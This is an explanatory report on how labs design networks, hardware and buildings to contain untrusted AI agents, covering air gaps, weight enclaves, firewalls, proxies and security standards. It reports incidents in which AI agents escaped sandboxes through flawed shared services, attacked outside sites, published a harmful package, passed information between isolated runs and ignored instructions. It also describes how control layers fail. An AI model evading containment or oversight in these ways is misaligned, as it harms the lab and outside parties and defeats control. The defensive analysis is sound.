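# Datacenter and hardware design for constraining AI agents inside a lab

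## What it takes for a limit on an AI agent to hold

Companies that develop large AI models run them in datacenters, buildings full of specialized chips, and increasingly let the models do research and engineering work there. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, start experiments and read the results, sometimes for hours before a person checks on it. The company, or lab, sets rules for its agents, such as not sending data to outside computers. Datacenter and hardware design for constraining agents covers the physical side of these rules, including which machines are on which network, how much data a cable can carry, who can cut the power and what code a chip accepts. These choices matter if an agent might try to break a rule and is skilled enough with computers to make progress.

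An untrusted agent is one that the lab assumes might work against its instructions. A lab can assume this as a precaution, without evidence that the model has bad aims.

### The work agents do inside a lab

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. They now do more of that work, and they also give more technical help and monitor training runs more. Staff said that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

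People still steer agents. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In newer OpenAI figures, reported in November by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded unaided at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models. But people can steer a task without watching everything the agent does. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect that as agents become faster and more numerous, people will probably be unable to observe a substantial fraction of what the agents do.

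Often, nobody outside the lab has examined the models doing this work. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that labs use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

### One action, followed through the cluster

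A research cluster is a large group of computers that share a network. Its expensive parts are the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do a model's computation. Each group of accelerators plugs into a host, an ordinary server with its own processor and operating system. A model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

Suppose an agent is asked to find out why a training run has slowed down. The model's weights sit in the memory of accelerators, which take in the text of the task and compute a continuation. The only output is text, part of which is formatted as a request to run a command, such as one that lists the run's latest errors.

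A program called the harness, running on a host, forwards that request to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent's code runs. The command starts there and needs log files from the cluster's shared storage, so the sandbox requests them over the internal network with a credential that proves it has permission. Storage is one of several shared services; others hold the lab's code or decide which job gets which accelerators. The result goes back to the harness, which adds it to the text, and the accelerators compute the next step.

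If the agent requests a newer version of a software library, the request may go through the network exit to the internet. Data leaving a protected network is called egress, and even a download involves some, because the request has to go out. Administrators configure, update, restart and power off the machines through a management network that runs alongside this one.

The names harness and sandbox come from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes an agent service the company runs for customers. An internal research cluster will differ in detail, but it needs something in each of these roles. The model can affect things only through other machines, and the lab owns all of them up to the network exit, so it can put a limit at each handover. But most of these machines are general-purpose computers running complicated software, and an agent that can find software flaws may be able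 to take some of them over.

### Three places to put the same rule

A control protocol is a lab's set of rules for what an untrusted agent may do, who or what checks it, and when the lab stops it. The lab needs a way to enforce these rules, whatever they are.

A rule is enforceable if it still holds when the agent takes over the software around it. For example, a lab can write into the agent's instructions that no data from a certain job may leave the cluster. This takes no effort and probably works most of the time, but it depends entirely on the model complying, which the lab has decided not to count on. Gekker and colleagues likewise argue that limits on agents in general need technical controls to back them, because a declared policy does not restrain anything.

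The lab can also enforce the rule in software on the machine where the agent's code runs, for instance with a firewall on the host. A careless agent then cannot break the rule by accident. But the firewall runs under the same operating system as the sandbox, so if the agent's code gets out of the sandbox and gains administrator rights, it can switch the firewall off and leave the status display showing it as on.

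Anthropic ran into a mild version of this problem in an early design that put the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, so code the model wrote ran next to the credentials for other services. One remedy was to issue credentials with fewer permissions. The engineers saw that this relied on a guess about what the model could not do with a limited credential, and models keep improving. They moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach; for custom tools, a separate proxy fetches them from a vault and makes the call. This limit is much better because it doesn't depend on how cleverly the model can use the credentials it has. It is still enforced by software, though, and works only as long as the sandbox and the proxy are secure.

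The remaining option is separate hardware, either a device on the outgoing line that limits how much data passes per hour or no outgoing line at all. Code on the host cannot change either one, whatever rights it has gained there. But many "separate" devices are small computers that accept commands over the management network. If the agent can reach that network, the device protects no better than another layer of software. Separate hardware is therefore not enough unless the agent also has no path to anything that can change the rule.

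Besides hardware constraints, Gekker and colleagues propose formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified under all conditions. One project they suggest is network infrastructure with a proven limit on how much an agent can upload. Most of this work has yet to be done. They rank human review, hardware constraints and formal verification above having agents check one another, because agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots.

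Hardware limits are also crude. A device on a cable can count bytes, but it cannot distinguish a bug report from part of the model's weights. It also cannot forbid sabotage, as a one-sentence instruction to the agent can. How much this matters depends on what the lab is trying to prevent.

### What a lab may want to prevent

Once a copy of a model's weights exists outside the lab, the developer has lost control of the model entirely, as Delaney and colleagues note, and whoever holds the copy can train the safety measures away. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or block. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research know-how, so a limit on how much data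 can leave the lab protects weights far better than it protects ideas.

An agent can harm outside systems while sending very little data. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A limit on the rate of outgoing data that would make stealing terabytes take years could still let an attack like that through.

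**Using the lab's computers for unapproved work.** An agent might start extra copies of itself, or train a model that nobody asked for, without sending any data outside the building. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacenters, Thiergart (2025) named a model taking control of the datacenter as one outcome that containment should hold off. Cutting the internet connection wouldn't prevent any of this. The relevant controls govern who may start jobs and who can turn machines off.

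**Sabotaging research.** Delaney and colleagues describe how a model could poison the training data it helps produce, or corrupt training code and evaluations, with effects that compound over later models and may be hard to detect. This is difficult to prevent with hardware because the agent needs no access beyond what its job requires, and a poisoned data file takes the same route to the same disk as a good one.

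**Altering records.** After an incident, investigators depend on logs of what each agent did. If an agent took over the machine that stores the logs, it could have altered them, so investigators can't trust them, and the lab may not find out that there was an incident.

Regulators have begun to ask about some of this. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Delaney and colleagues quote, commits its signatories to guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

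### How an agent differs from a thief

A thief from outside has to get in, find the model weights and get out with them, and much of computer security is about preventing the first step. An AI agent starts inside, with working credentials and a reason to be there. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) takes its definition of an insider from personnel security: someone who has been given trust and legitimate access and exploits that access in ways that could cause harm. The paper argues that the definition covers AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Writing about models in government settings, the AI safety organization Apollo Research calls their potential insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind.

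AI agents differ from both employees and outside attackers in ways that bear directly on hardware. Gekker and colleagues describe them as a mix of the two, because they need broad access to do their jobs, as employees do, but can act in great numbers and at machine speed, as outside attackers can. Security teams confine large groups of users with fixed, automatic limits, and they check a few trusted engineers through human effort, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive command. Agents need too much access for the narrow limits and produce too much work for the human checks. Letting a second agent approve the command does not help much if both would make the same mistake.

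The agent may also maintain the system that confines it. Agents already write infrastructure code and troubleshoot the research cluster, and labs are bringing models into code review and security monitoring. A single model could therefore end up drafting a firewall change, reviewing it and monitoring for alarms, a combination of roles that would be very valuable to an outside thief.

One advantage the lab has is that its agents need a person's help to act physically. As Gekker and colleagues point out, they cannot plug in a USB device, follow an employee through a door or read a password in a notebook on their own. An agent might persuade someone to help, but it cannot itself reconnect a cable that a technician has removed, however good it is at breaking software. This is probably the best single argument for physical limits. The lab also owes its own agents no privacy, so it can inspect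 all of their traffic, which a cloud company could not do with its customers' traffic.

### RAND's five Security Levels

Most discussion of datacenter security for AI uses a scale from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can likely withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

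| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded datacenters |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Tighter access to the weights, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
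| 4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output rate, hardware protection for logs, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The step to Level 4 matters most for enforceable rules. From that level up, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it wants the key security assumptions built into hardware, even if that means changing how datacenters are set up. RAND was considering spies working for a capable state, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that can take over a host.

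The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 but were sharply divided on the higher levels. Some thought Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. According to the report, Level 5 was impossible at the time. Nevo, the report's first author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top states. Labs do not publish their level, but Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3.

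The scale has a narrower purpose than its popularity suggests. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights by people and organizations. Its list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, but not a model turning against its own lab. Even *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for Level 5, counts misaligned models as an insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

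Much of the scale is still useful against agents. A hardware limit on output, for example, slows the copying of model weights no matter who starts it. But a lab could meet every requirement of Level 4 and still have little protection against an agent that corrupts an evaluation or runs unapproved jobs. Some of the insider measures, like employee integrity tests and security training, also have no obvious equivalent for a model running in many copies at once.

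## Separating the weights from the places where agents run code

A model can run only where its weights are, but the code it writes can run on any machine the lab chooses. If both run on the same network, code that escapes an agent's sandbox may be able to reach the weights. The first design decision is therefore which machines to put in the same zone, meaning a group of machines inside a controlled boundary. The draft standard for Level 5 by Thiergart and colleagues is probably the most detailed public proposal.

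The document was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and wants AI labs to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs, work on the technical side. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026 and covers only what a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. A lab that had made these preparations could switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. The design is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating its AI research, so it has to leave room for agents that write and run experiments all day.

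The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach Level 5. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS, the task force plans to build a prototype datacenter with frontier labs. It also wants to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap.

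### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

In the draft, the whole network on which a lab develops, trains and internally uses its models is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. The network can include an office in another city where researchers work, connected by an encrypted link. The link uses at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

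Data from outside, such as training text or code, first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software there screens it for content meant to corrupt a model or hijack an agent, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best screening available today will not stop a sophisticated attacker.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a site that hold the weights of the lab's most sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to them. Those machines train, fine-tune and run the models, and support research into how they work internally. An enclave runs only programs that the lab has tested and signed. The cryptographic signature lets a machine check that a program is exactly the one the lab approved. The draft also bans interactive coding in an enclave, so nobody can write and run code there on the spot.

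The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, which is somewhat confusing because each one is connected to the rest of the lab's network. Each enclave needs that connection to receive approved code and send out the model's answers. Hardware caps how much data can leave.

Confined environments sit in the wider network, outside the enclaves. They are physical or virtual machines with few privileges, and they can run code that has not passed the lab's full human review. Their main purpose is to let models write and run research experiments. Less sensitive models can also run in the wider network.

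### One AI-written experiment

Suppose the lab asks its most capable model to find out whether a new mix of training data makes a small model better at mathematics. The request enters the enclave, where accelerators compute a reply containing a training script. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a program in the enclave could strip out the model's intermediate reasoning before the reply leaves, to save outgoing capacity. Any monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of trouble would then have to run inside the enclave.

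The script starts in a confined environment, on accelerators that hold the small model, and crashes. The error message goes back into the enclave, the large model writes a corrected script, and this repeats until the script works. No person has to approve each round, and the large model's weights stay in the enclave throughout.

If the new data mix works, the lab may want to use it to train the large model. That run needs direct access to the large model's weights, so the code has to go into the enclave, and the lab has to test and sign it first. The same applies to experiments that fine-tune the large model or examine its internals. The design would probably slow research down most here, because an agent fixing a crash would have to wait for new testing and a new signature after every change to the script.

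The draft also mentions a more cautious arrangement, in which the capable model sends out only a high-level plan and less capable models in the wider network carry it out. The stated purpose is to save bandwidth, but the arrangement may be more valuable as a control, because a weaker model that the lab has less reason to suspect would write the code. The plan could still be misleading.

If the script is malicious and breaks out of its confined environment, it ends up in a network with no internet connection and no copy of the large model. To steal the weights, it would have to get into an enclave that runs only signed code, move a very large file through a link designed to be too slow for it, and then get that file across the air gap. In a cluster without these divisions, breaking out of the confined environment might be enough to steal the weights.

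The wider network has much less protection but holds a lot of what a lab cares about. RAND points out that a lab can gather its weights in one place but not its research know-how, which is spread over code on developers' drives, documents, collaboration tools and people's heads. An escaped agent could read much of what is written down, although the air gap would limit what the agent could do with it. The agent could also tamper with other experiments, or with training data that the lab later moves into an enclave.

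Signing does not solve this, because a signature shows only that the lab approved a program, and an approved program can still contain a subtle flaw or train on poisoned data. Protection against sabotage therefore depends on how well the lab tests programs before signing them. This is a weakness if agents write much of the code and help review it.

### How well a confined environment confines

A common way to isolate a program is to run it in a container, which separates its files and processes from others on the same machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for AI agents, explains why containers are too weak for agent-written code. Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of its operating system, and a single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape.

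The framework describes two stronger options. gVisor places a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which slows down programs that make many requests to the operating system. Kata Containers runs the program in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. With either, the framework recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused sandbox can carry contamination from one user to the next.

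The draft standard calls for a physical or virtual machine, so an ordinary container would not be enough. But the two offer quite different protection against a skilled agent, because virtual machines on one host share its hardware and depend on software to keep them apart. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn that attackers can break out of virtual machines as well as containers.

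If agents run code on a separate physical machine, a program that takes over the operating system gains that machine and whatever it can reach through its network cable. This is much closer to an enforceable separation, provided the agent cannot reconfigure the network equipment at the other end of the cable. It costs more, since a small experiment may leave most of a machine idle. The draft leaves the choice to the lab.

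### What the building adds

The draft's building rules draw on ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle especially sensitive intelligence. Every machine and workplace on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area. A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information. The two zones can share a building if their networks are completely separate.

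This zoning is useful against an agent because the edge of the network follows a physical wall, which a technician can walk along to look for cables that should not be there. Network diagrams are a less reliable check because they go out of date, and an agent with enough access could alter one.

Much of the rest guards against people and does little about an agent whose code is already running inside a Red Zone. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that muffles speech, and the draft bans windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and sensors detect movement inside.

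Computers emit faint electromagnetic signals from which a well-equipped spy can extract information, so Red Zones need shielded walls and specially conditioned power. For enclave machines that process the most sensitive models, the draft adds shielded racks that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for the racks: states might spy on the machines, and an advanced model might vary a machine's emissions to communicate covertly. The model would need someone listening nearby. Leaking terabytes of weights this way seems far-fetched, but a short message is easier to imagine. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

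The ban on wireless devices is simpler and probably protects better against an agent. If a server has a working radio, software on it might connect to a device outside the lab's control, which would break the air gap. The draft tells labs to physically remove or disable wireless capabilities. Removal is better, because if a lab disables a radio only by changing a setting, an agent with administrator rights may be able to change it back. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones, so an agent that takes over a computer there cannot use it to watch or listen to the staff.

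At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs a constant escort. The rule makes it harder for a bribed or disgruntled employee to act alone. It should also help against an agent that needs someone to plug in a cable, because the agent would have to win over one person without alarming the other. A convincing but false maintenance request could still fool both.

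Each weight enclave also has to fit in a single facility. This helps constrain agents because everything with direct access to the weights sits behind one boundary that the lab can inspect, with no long-distance cable inside the enclave. The draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If agents were the only concern, a rack with its own network equipment might be enough, since a separate room mainly keeps out people.

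### Misaligned models in the draft

Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models, but Thiergart and colleagues argue that the defenses against states overlap substantially with those a lab would need against its own models.

The overlap is large for theft of weights but much smaller for sabotage by an agent doing its assigned job, because the design is meant to let that agent write and run experiments.

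The draft's personnel rules divide employees into five levels, with background checks, monitoring and travel rules that become stricter as access increases. No comparable rules set out how a lab should decide which models may write code for an enclave, or what should make it withdraw a model's access. Apollo Research describes a similar gap in government, where insider-risk policies and detection programs have not yet been adapted to misaligned AI.

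### The cost to training across several sites

The single-facility rule could be very expensive. A datacenter can run into limits on power and cooling, and Guo and Tomlinson describe how companies get around these limits by training one model at several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects its datacenters with dedicated fiber-optic cables to train a single model across them in nearly real time.

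For the most sensitive models, the draft standard allows a lab to have enclaves at several sites but not to connect them directly by network. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outgoing limit must travel on encrypted physical media, so in practice someone carries drives between sites.

Restricting transfers between sites interferes with training. In a common arrangement, each site processes different data and computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every weight in the model. The sites combine their gradients, update their copies of the weights and start the next step. Without compression, a gradient is roughly as large as the model, so a link too slow for stealing the weights is also too slow for sharing gradients. If a step takes 30 seconds, the sites need to exchange gradients 2,880 times a day, and a daily courier would allow only one exchange.

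Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule, or may need very different methods. In one example, which they call speculative, the sites use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

They also list the rule among their main open questions. They do not know whether a lab can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence and for ideas on how to train without one.

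That question is mostly about spies, who might tap the line or exploit a flaw in the encryption devices. If an agent sends weights from one enclave to another over a secure link, the weights are still inside the lab. A lab that worried only about its own agents could therefore reasonably argue for fast links between enclaves, as long as the agents could not redirect the traffic. But an agent that took over one enclave would then have a much better path to the next. Few labs are likely to worry only about agents, so the decision will probably depend on how well the links can be protected from spies.

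### How NIST divides a datacenter

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, numbered SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The draft is voluntary for companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that NIST's security publications have often become part of regulation and federal contracts, so it could still greatly influence how companies build data centers.

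The zones, which come from earlier NIST work on supercomputers, group machines by what they do. The Level 5 draft groups machines mainly by how close they are to the weights, so the two schemes match only loosely.

| NIST zone | What it contains | Nearest match in the Level 5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators and hosts that train and run models | Weight enclaves for the most sensitive models, the wider network for other work |
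| Data storage | Training data, models and other files | Sensitive weights in enclaves, most other data outside them |
| Access | Logins, data transfers and a gateway for requests to models | A staging area for incoming data, with no public access |
| Management | Configuration, job scheduling, monitoring and logs | No separate zone |

Dividing a datacenter by function, as NIST's zones do, helps keep ordinary users away from the administrators' tools. But it puts the accelerators that hold the weights in the same zone as machines that run other computing jobs, which could include code that agents have written. A datacenter could follow NIST's zones exactly and still have no boundary between an agent's sandbox and the weights.

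Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, under which every user, device and program has to keep proving that it may do what it is asking to do, and human approval for critical steps, such as putting a model into production. These measures are sensible, but software would usually carry them out, so they may not be enforceable. The draft also mentions that some high-security datacenters can limit how fast data passes through their gateways.

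The two drafts also describe different kinds of datacenter. NIST's serves many customers and has to let their requests in. The Level 5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab that wanted to sell access to a model would have to run a copy outside the network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect more of the value of the most capable models to come from internal research.

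NIST's draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which a related project will cover. Its discussion of insider threats briefly mentions agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as insiders because they act autonomously, but the draft includes no separate zone for the code that agents run.

NIST's scheme has one advantage for constraining agents, a separate zone for management machines. Version 0.1 of the Level 5 draft does not separate these machines, even though an agent that controlled them could undo many of the other limits.

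## Cutting or narrowing the network connection

Separate zones keep code that escapes a sandbox away from the weights, but that code can still reach the internet if any machine in its own zone has a route there. Research code usually needs a few things from the internet, mostly software libraries and data, so labs have preferred to narrow the connection rather than remove it. Narrowed connections failed several times in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic published enough detail to show where the weaker arrangements fail.

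### A list of approved destinations

The loosest arrangement is a list of outside addresses that the cluster's machines may contact. A firewall at the network exit blocks outgoing connections to any address not on the list. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so somebody has to decide on each exception.

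Almost any research can continue under such a list. An agent can download a dataset from Hugging Face or install a library from a public registry (a site where programmers share packages of code) without waiting for a person. But many of these sites also accept uploads, so a firewall that checks only the destination will let an agent publish a file on GitHub as well as download one. The lab needs a working firewall and a correct list, and it also has to rely on every approved site, although it runs none of those sites.

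In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that had found an improvement on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it. Earlier models had been less persistent and found none.

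Anthropic's own incidents had a simpler cause. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular. In these tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a fictional network, and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Models broke into the real systems of three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew the connection was open until Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed, so at least some tests had probably run with an open connection for half a year before anyone noticed. A much wider search after that found no other cases of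 similar severity.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. A list of approved sites might not have stopped this by itself, because PyPI is one of the first sites a lab would put on it. But the model also needed an email account to register there, and a strict list would have left out the email provider.

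Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. After a longer study, it judged the models more harshly, saying they had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline, as everyone involved thought they were.

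Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows internally:

- By default, the sandbox may connect to only one outside destination, the interface through which the tester's software exchanges text with the model. The keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
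- Before a series of runs, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to escape, offline and under close human supervision.
- Prompts tell the model not to access the internet. They do not assert that it has no access, which was the false statement in all four incidents.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends any run that goes beyond its stated scope.

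If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. This exception carries risk. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

The sandbox rule amounts to an approved list with one entry. That entry has to stay while Anthropic keeps the weights, because the tester's machines need to reach the model. An air gap would require a copy of the weights at the tester's site, and each extra copy is another that somebody could steal.

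### An internal proxy or package mirror

A lab can also remove public sites from the allowlist and route requests through its own server. A proxy receives a request from the sandbox, fetches the page or file, and returns it. A package mirror does the same for software libraries and keeps copies for later requests. The sandbox then has no direct contact with outside machines, and the lab can refuse requests, scan what arrives, and record who requested what, all in one place. Most experiments run as before, but agents can't use interactive websites or publish anything unless the proxy supports it.

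According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run in its research environment before July 2026 had its own container, and internal mirrors supplied packages so that containers would not have to contact public registries. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules. The rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI describes this as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

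The server in the middle is the component that must not fail. The sandbox can reach it, and it has internet access so that it can fetch things. In July, agents without direct internet access got out through a shared internal service of this kind and then broke into Hugging Face.

The incident shows that "no direct internet access" is a weak guarantee. The phrase describes one cable or one firewall rule, but an agent can use any chain of machines that leads outside the lab. A package mirror is also ordinary business software, and its makers had no particular reason to expect users to spend days looking for flaws in it.

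In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) puts at least as much blame on how OpenAI ran the system as on the agents' skill. He points out that a team inside the company saw warning signs in late May, but OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service. Even then, by his account, it applied "a band-aid" and rebuilt the machine without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green suspects that the known events may be a small part of the total, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

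If he is right about the maintenance, somebody has to patch the proxy promptly for as long as it runs and respond to the first sign of unusual activity, because the agents can try again to get past it at any hour.

A stricter version drops the live connection and gives agents a stored copy of the part of the web they need. OpenAI was doing this in September 2026 while training a model on search tasks. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent's traffic should have gone only to the offline copy. On September 20, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that in its safety case, its argument that the run was safe, it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

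The network still had some route to the outside, and only software blocked it. The stored copy did not cause the problem here.

### A second, independent firewall layer

A lab can enforce network rules both at the sandbox and at the edge of the cluster, on different equipment, to try to prevent a single failure from letting unauthorized traffic out. This allows about the same research as a single layer, but maintainers have to make two changes for every legitimate exception.

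OpenAI began rebuilding its research network along these lines after July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and went through the workloads one at a time. The strictest rules apply to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model then in development that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.

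**Internet access.** OpenAI prohibits high-risk and untrusted workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another system, and enforces this with technical controls. Specific workflows that need web content can use a service that supplies stored copies. Other research may be allowed to use the service, or to have it fetch live pages, on a case-by-case basis. OpenAI is also limiting outbound traffic from its research clusters in general to a small set of approved destinations, and closing side routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links to other networks.

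High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. These controls limit which internal and external machines the code can reach.

**Boundaries that workloads cannot modify.** Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the restrictions. Further controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary or opening a new route out. Of the changes, this one comes closest to making the rule enforceable, because software can edit network rules in a cloud. OpenAI's description does not specify whether the boundaries sit on separate hardware or which accounts can still change them.

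**Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still need, and it has removed some shared ones. Sharing was itself a problem because agents in runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart had used the package service to pass information to each other.

The remaining connections also have alarms for intrusions and for unusual amounts of outgoing data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these measures are meant to ensure that taking over a single workload or service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

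That aim depends on the two layers failing separately. Two firewalls that run the same software have the same flaws, and if one administrator account configures both, an agent needs only that account to get past them. Two layers can also defend against different attacks. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, recommends combining Red Hat's sandboxed containers with NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenShell catches data on its way out but cannot stop an attack on the operating system's kernel, while Red Hat's containers confine a kernel attack but do not filter traffic. As Geiger argues, the pair covers more kinds of attack than either product alone, but only one of the products defends against each kind. OpenAI's plan is better in this respect because both of its layers restrict the network.

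The virtual machine is probably a weak layer of containment. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment by the security firm Trail of Bits with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded often enough to convince the experimenter that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. There is too much software to attack, and even a harmless feature like a display adds more.

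The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI published its plan, while the company was still moving workloads to the new controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made since July were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with all other use of them with tools, until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further.

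OpenAI's findings during the pause are stronger evidence against narrow connections than either escape. After July, OpenAI had reduced the number of connections its models could use but kept some for collecting measurements, storing logs and checking identities. It then used a large amount of computing power to run agents that searched the training environment for weaknesses. According to a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), the agents found flaws in nearly all of these services, and each flaw gave them some limited internet access. These were routine administrative services that the lab had already decided it could not do without.

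OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network limits and informed the vendors. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on October 23 that frontier models get no internet access during training under a new policy. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models then resumed. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its other safeguards good enough. The policy goes well beyond narrowing the connection, but patches and tighter limits are still mostly software, and the reports don't indicate that anyone physically disconnected the network.

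### A one-way link

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so software there cannot send a reply over the link, whatever privileges an agent has gained.

A lab that uses a one-way network link has to choose its direction. To keep an agent from sending data out, the link has to point inward, so that software, papers and training data can come in but nothing can go out through it. Power plants often point these links outward, so that engineers elsewhere can read measurements but no commands can get in.

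Research under this arrangement is possible but clumsy. An agent that lacks a library cannot ask for it, because the request would be outgoing data. People outside have to guess what the cluster will need and send it in advance, for example by regularly copying in a whole package registry. The receiver also cannot report that a file arrived damaged, so the sender has to transmit files more than once or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

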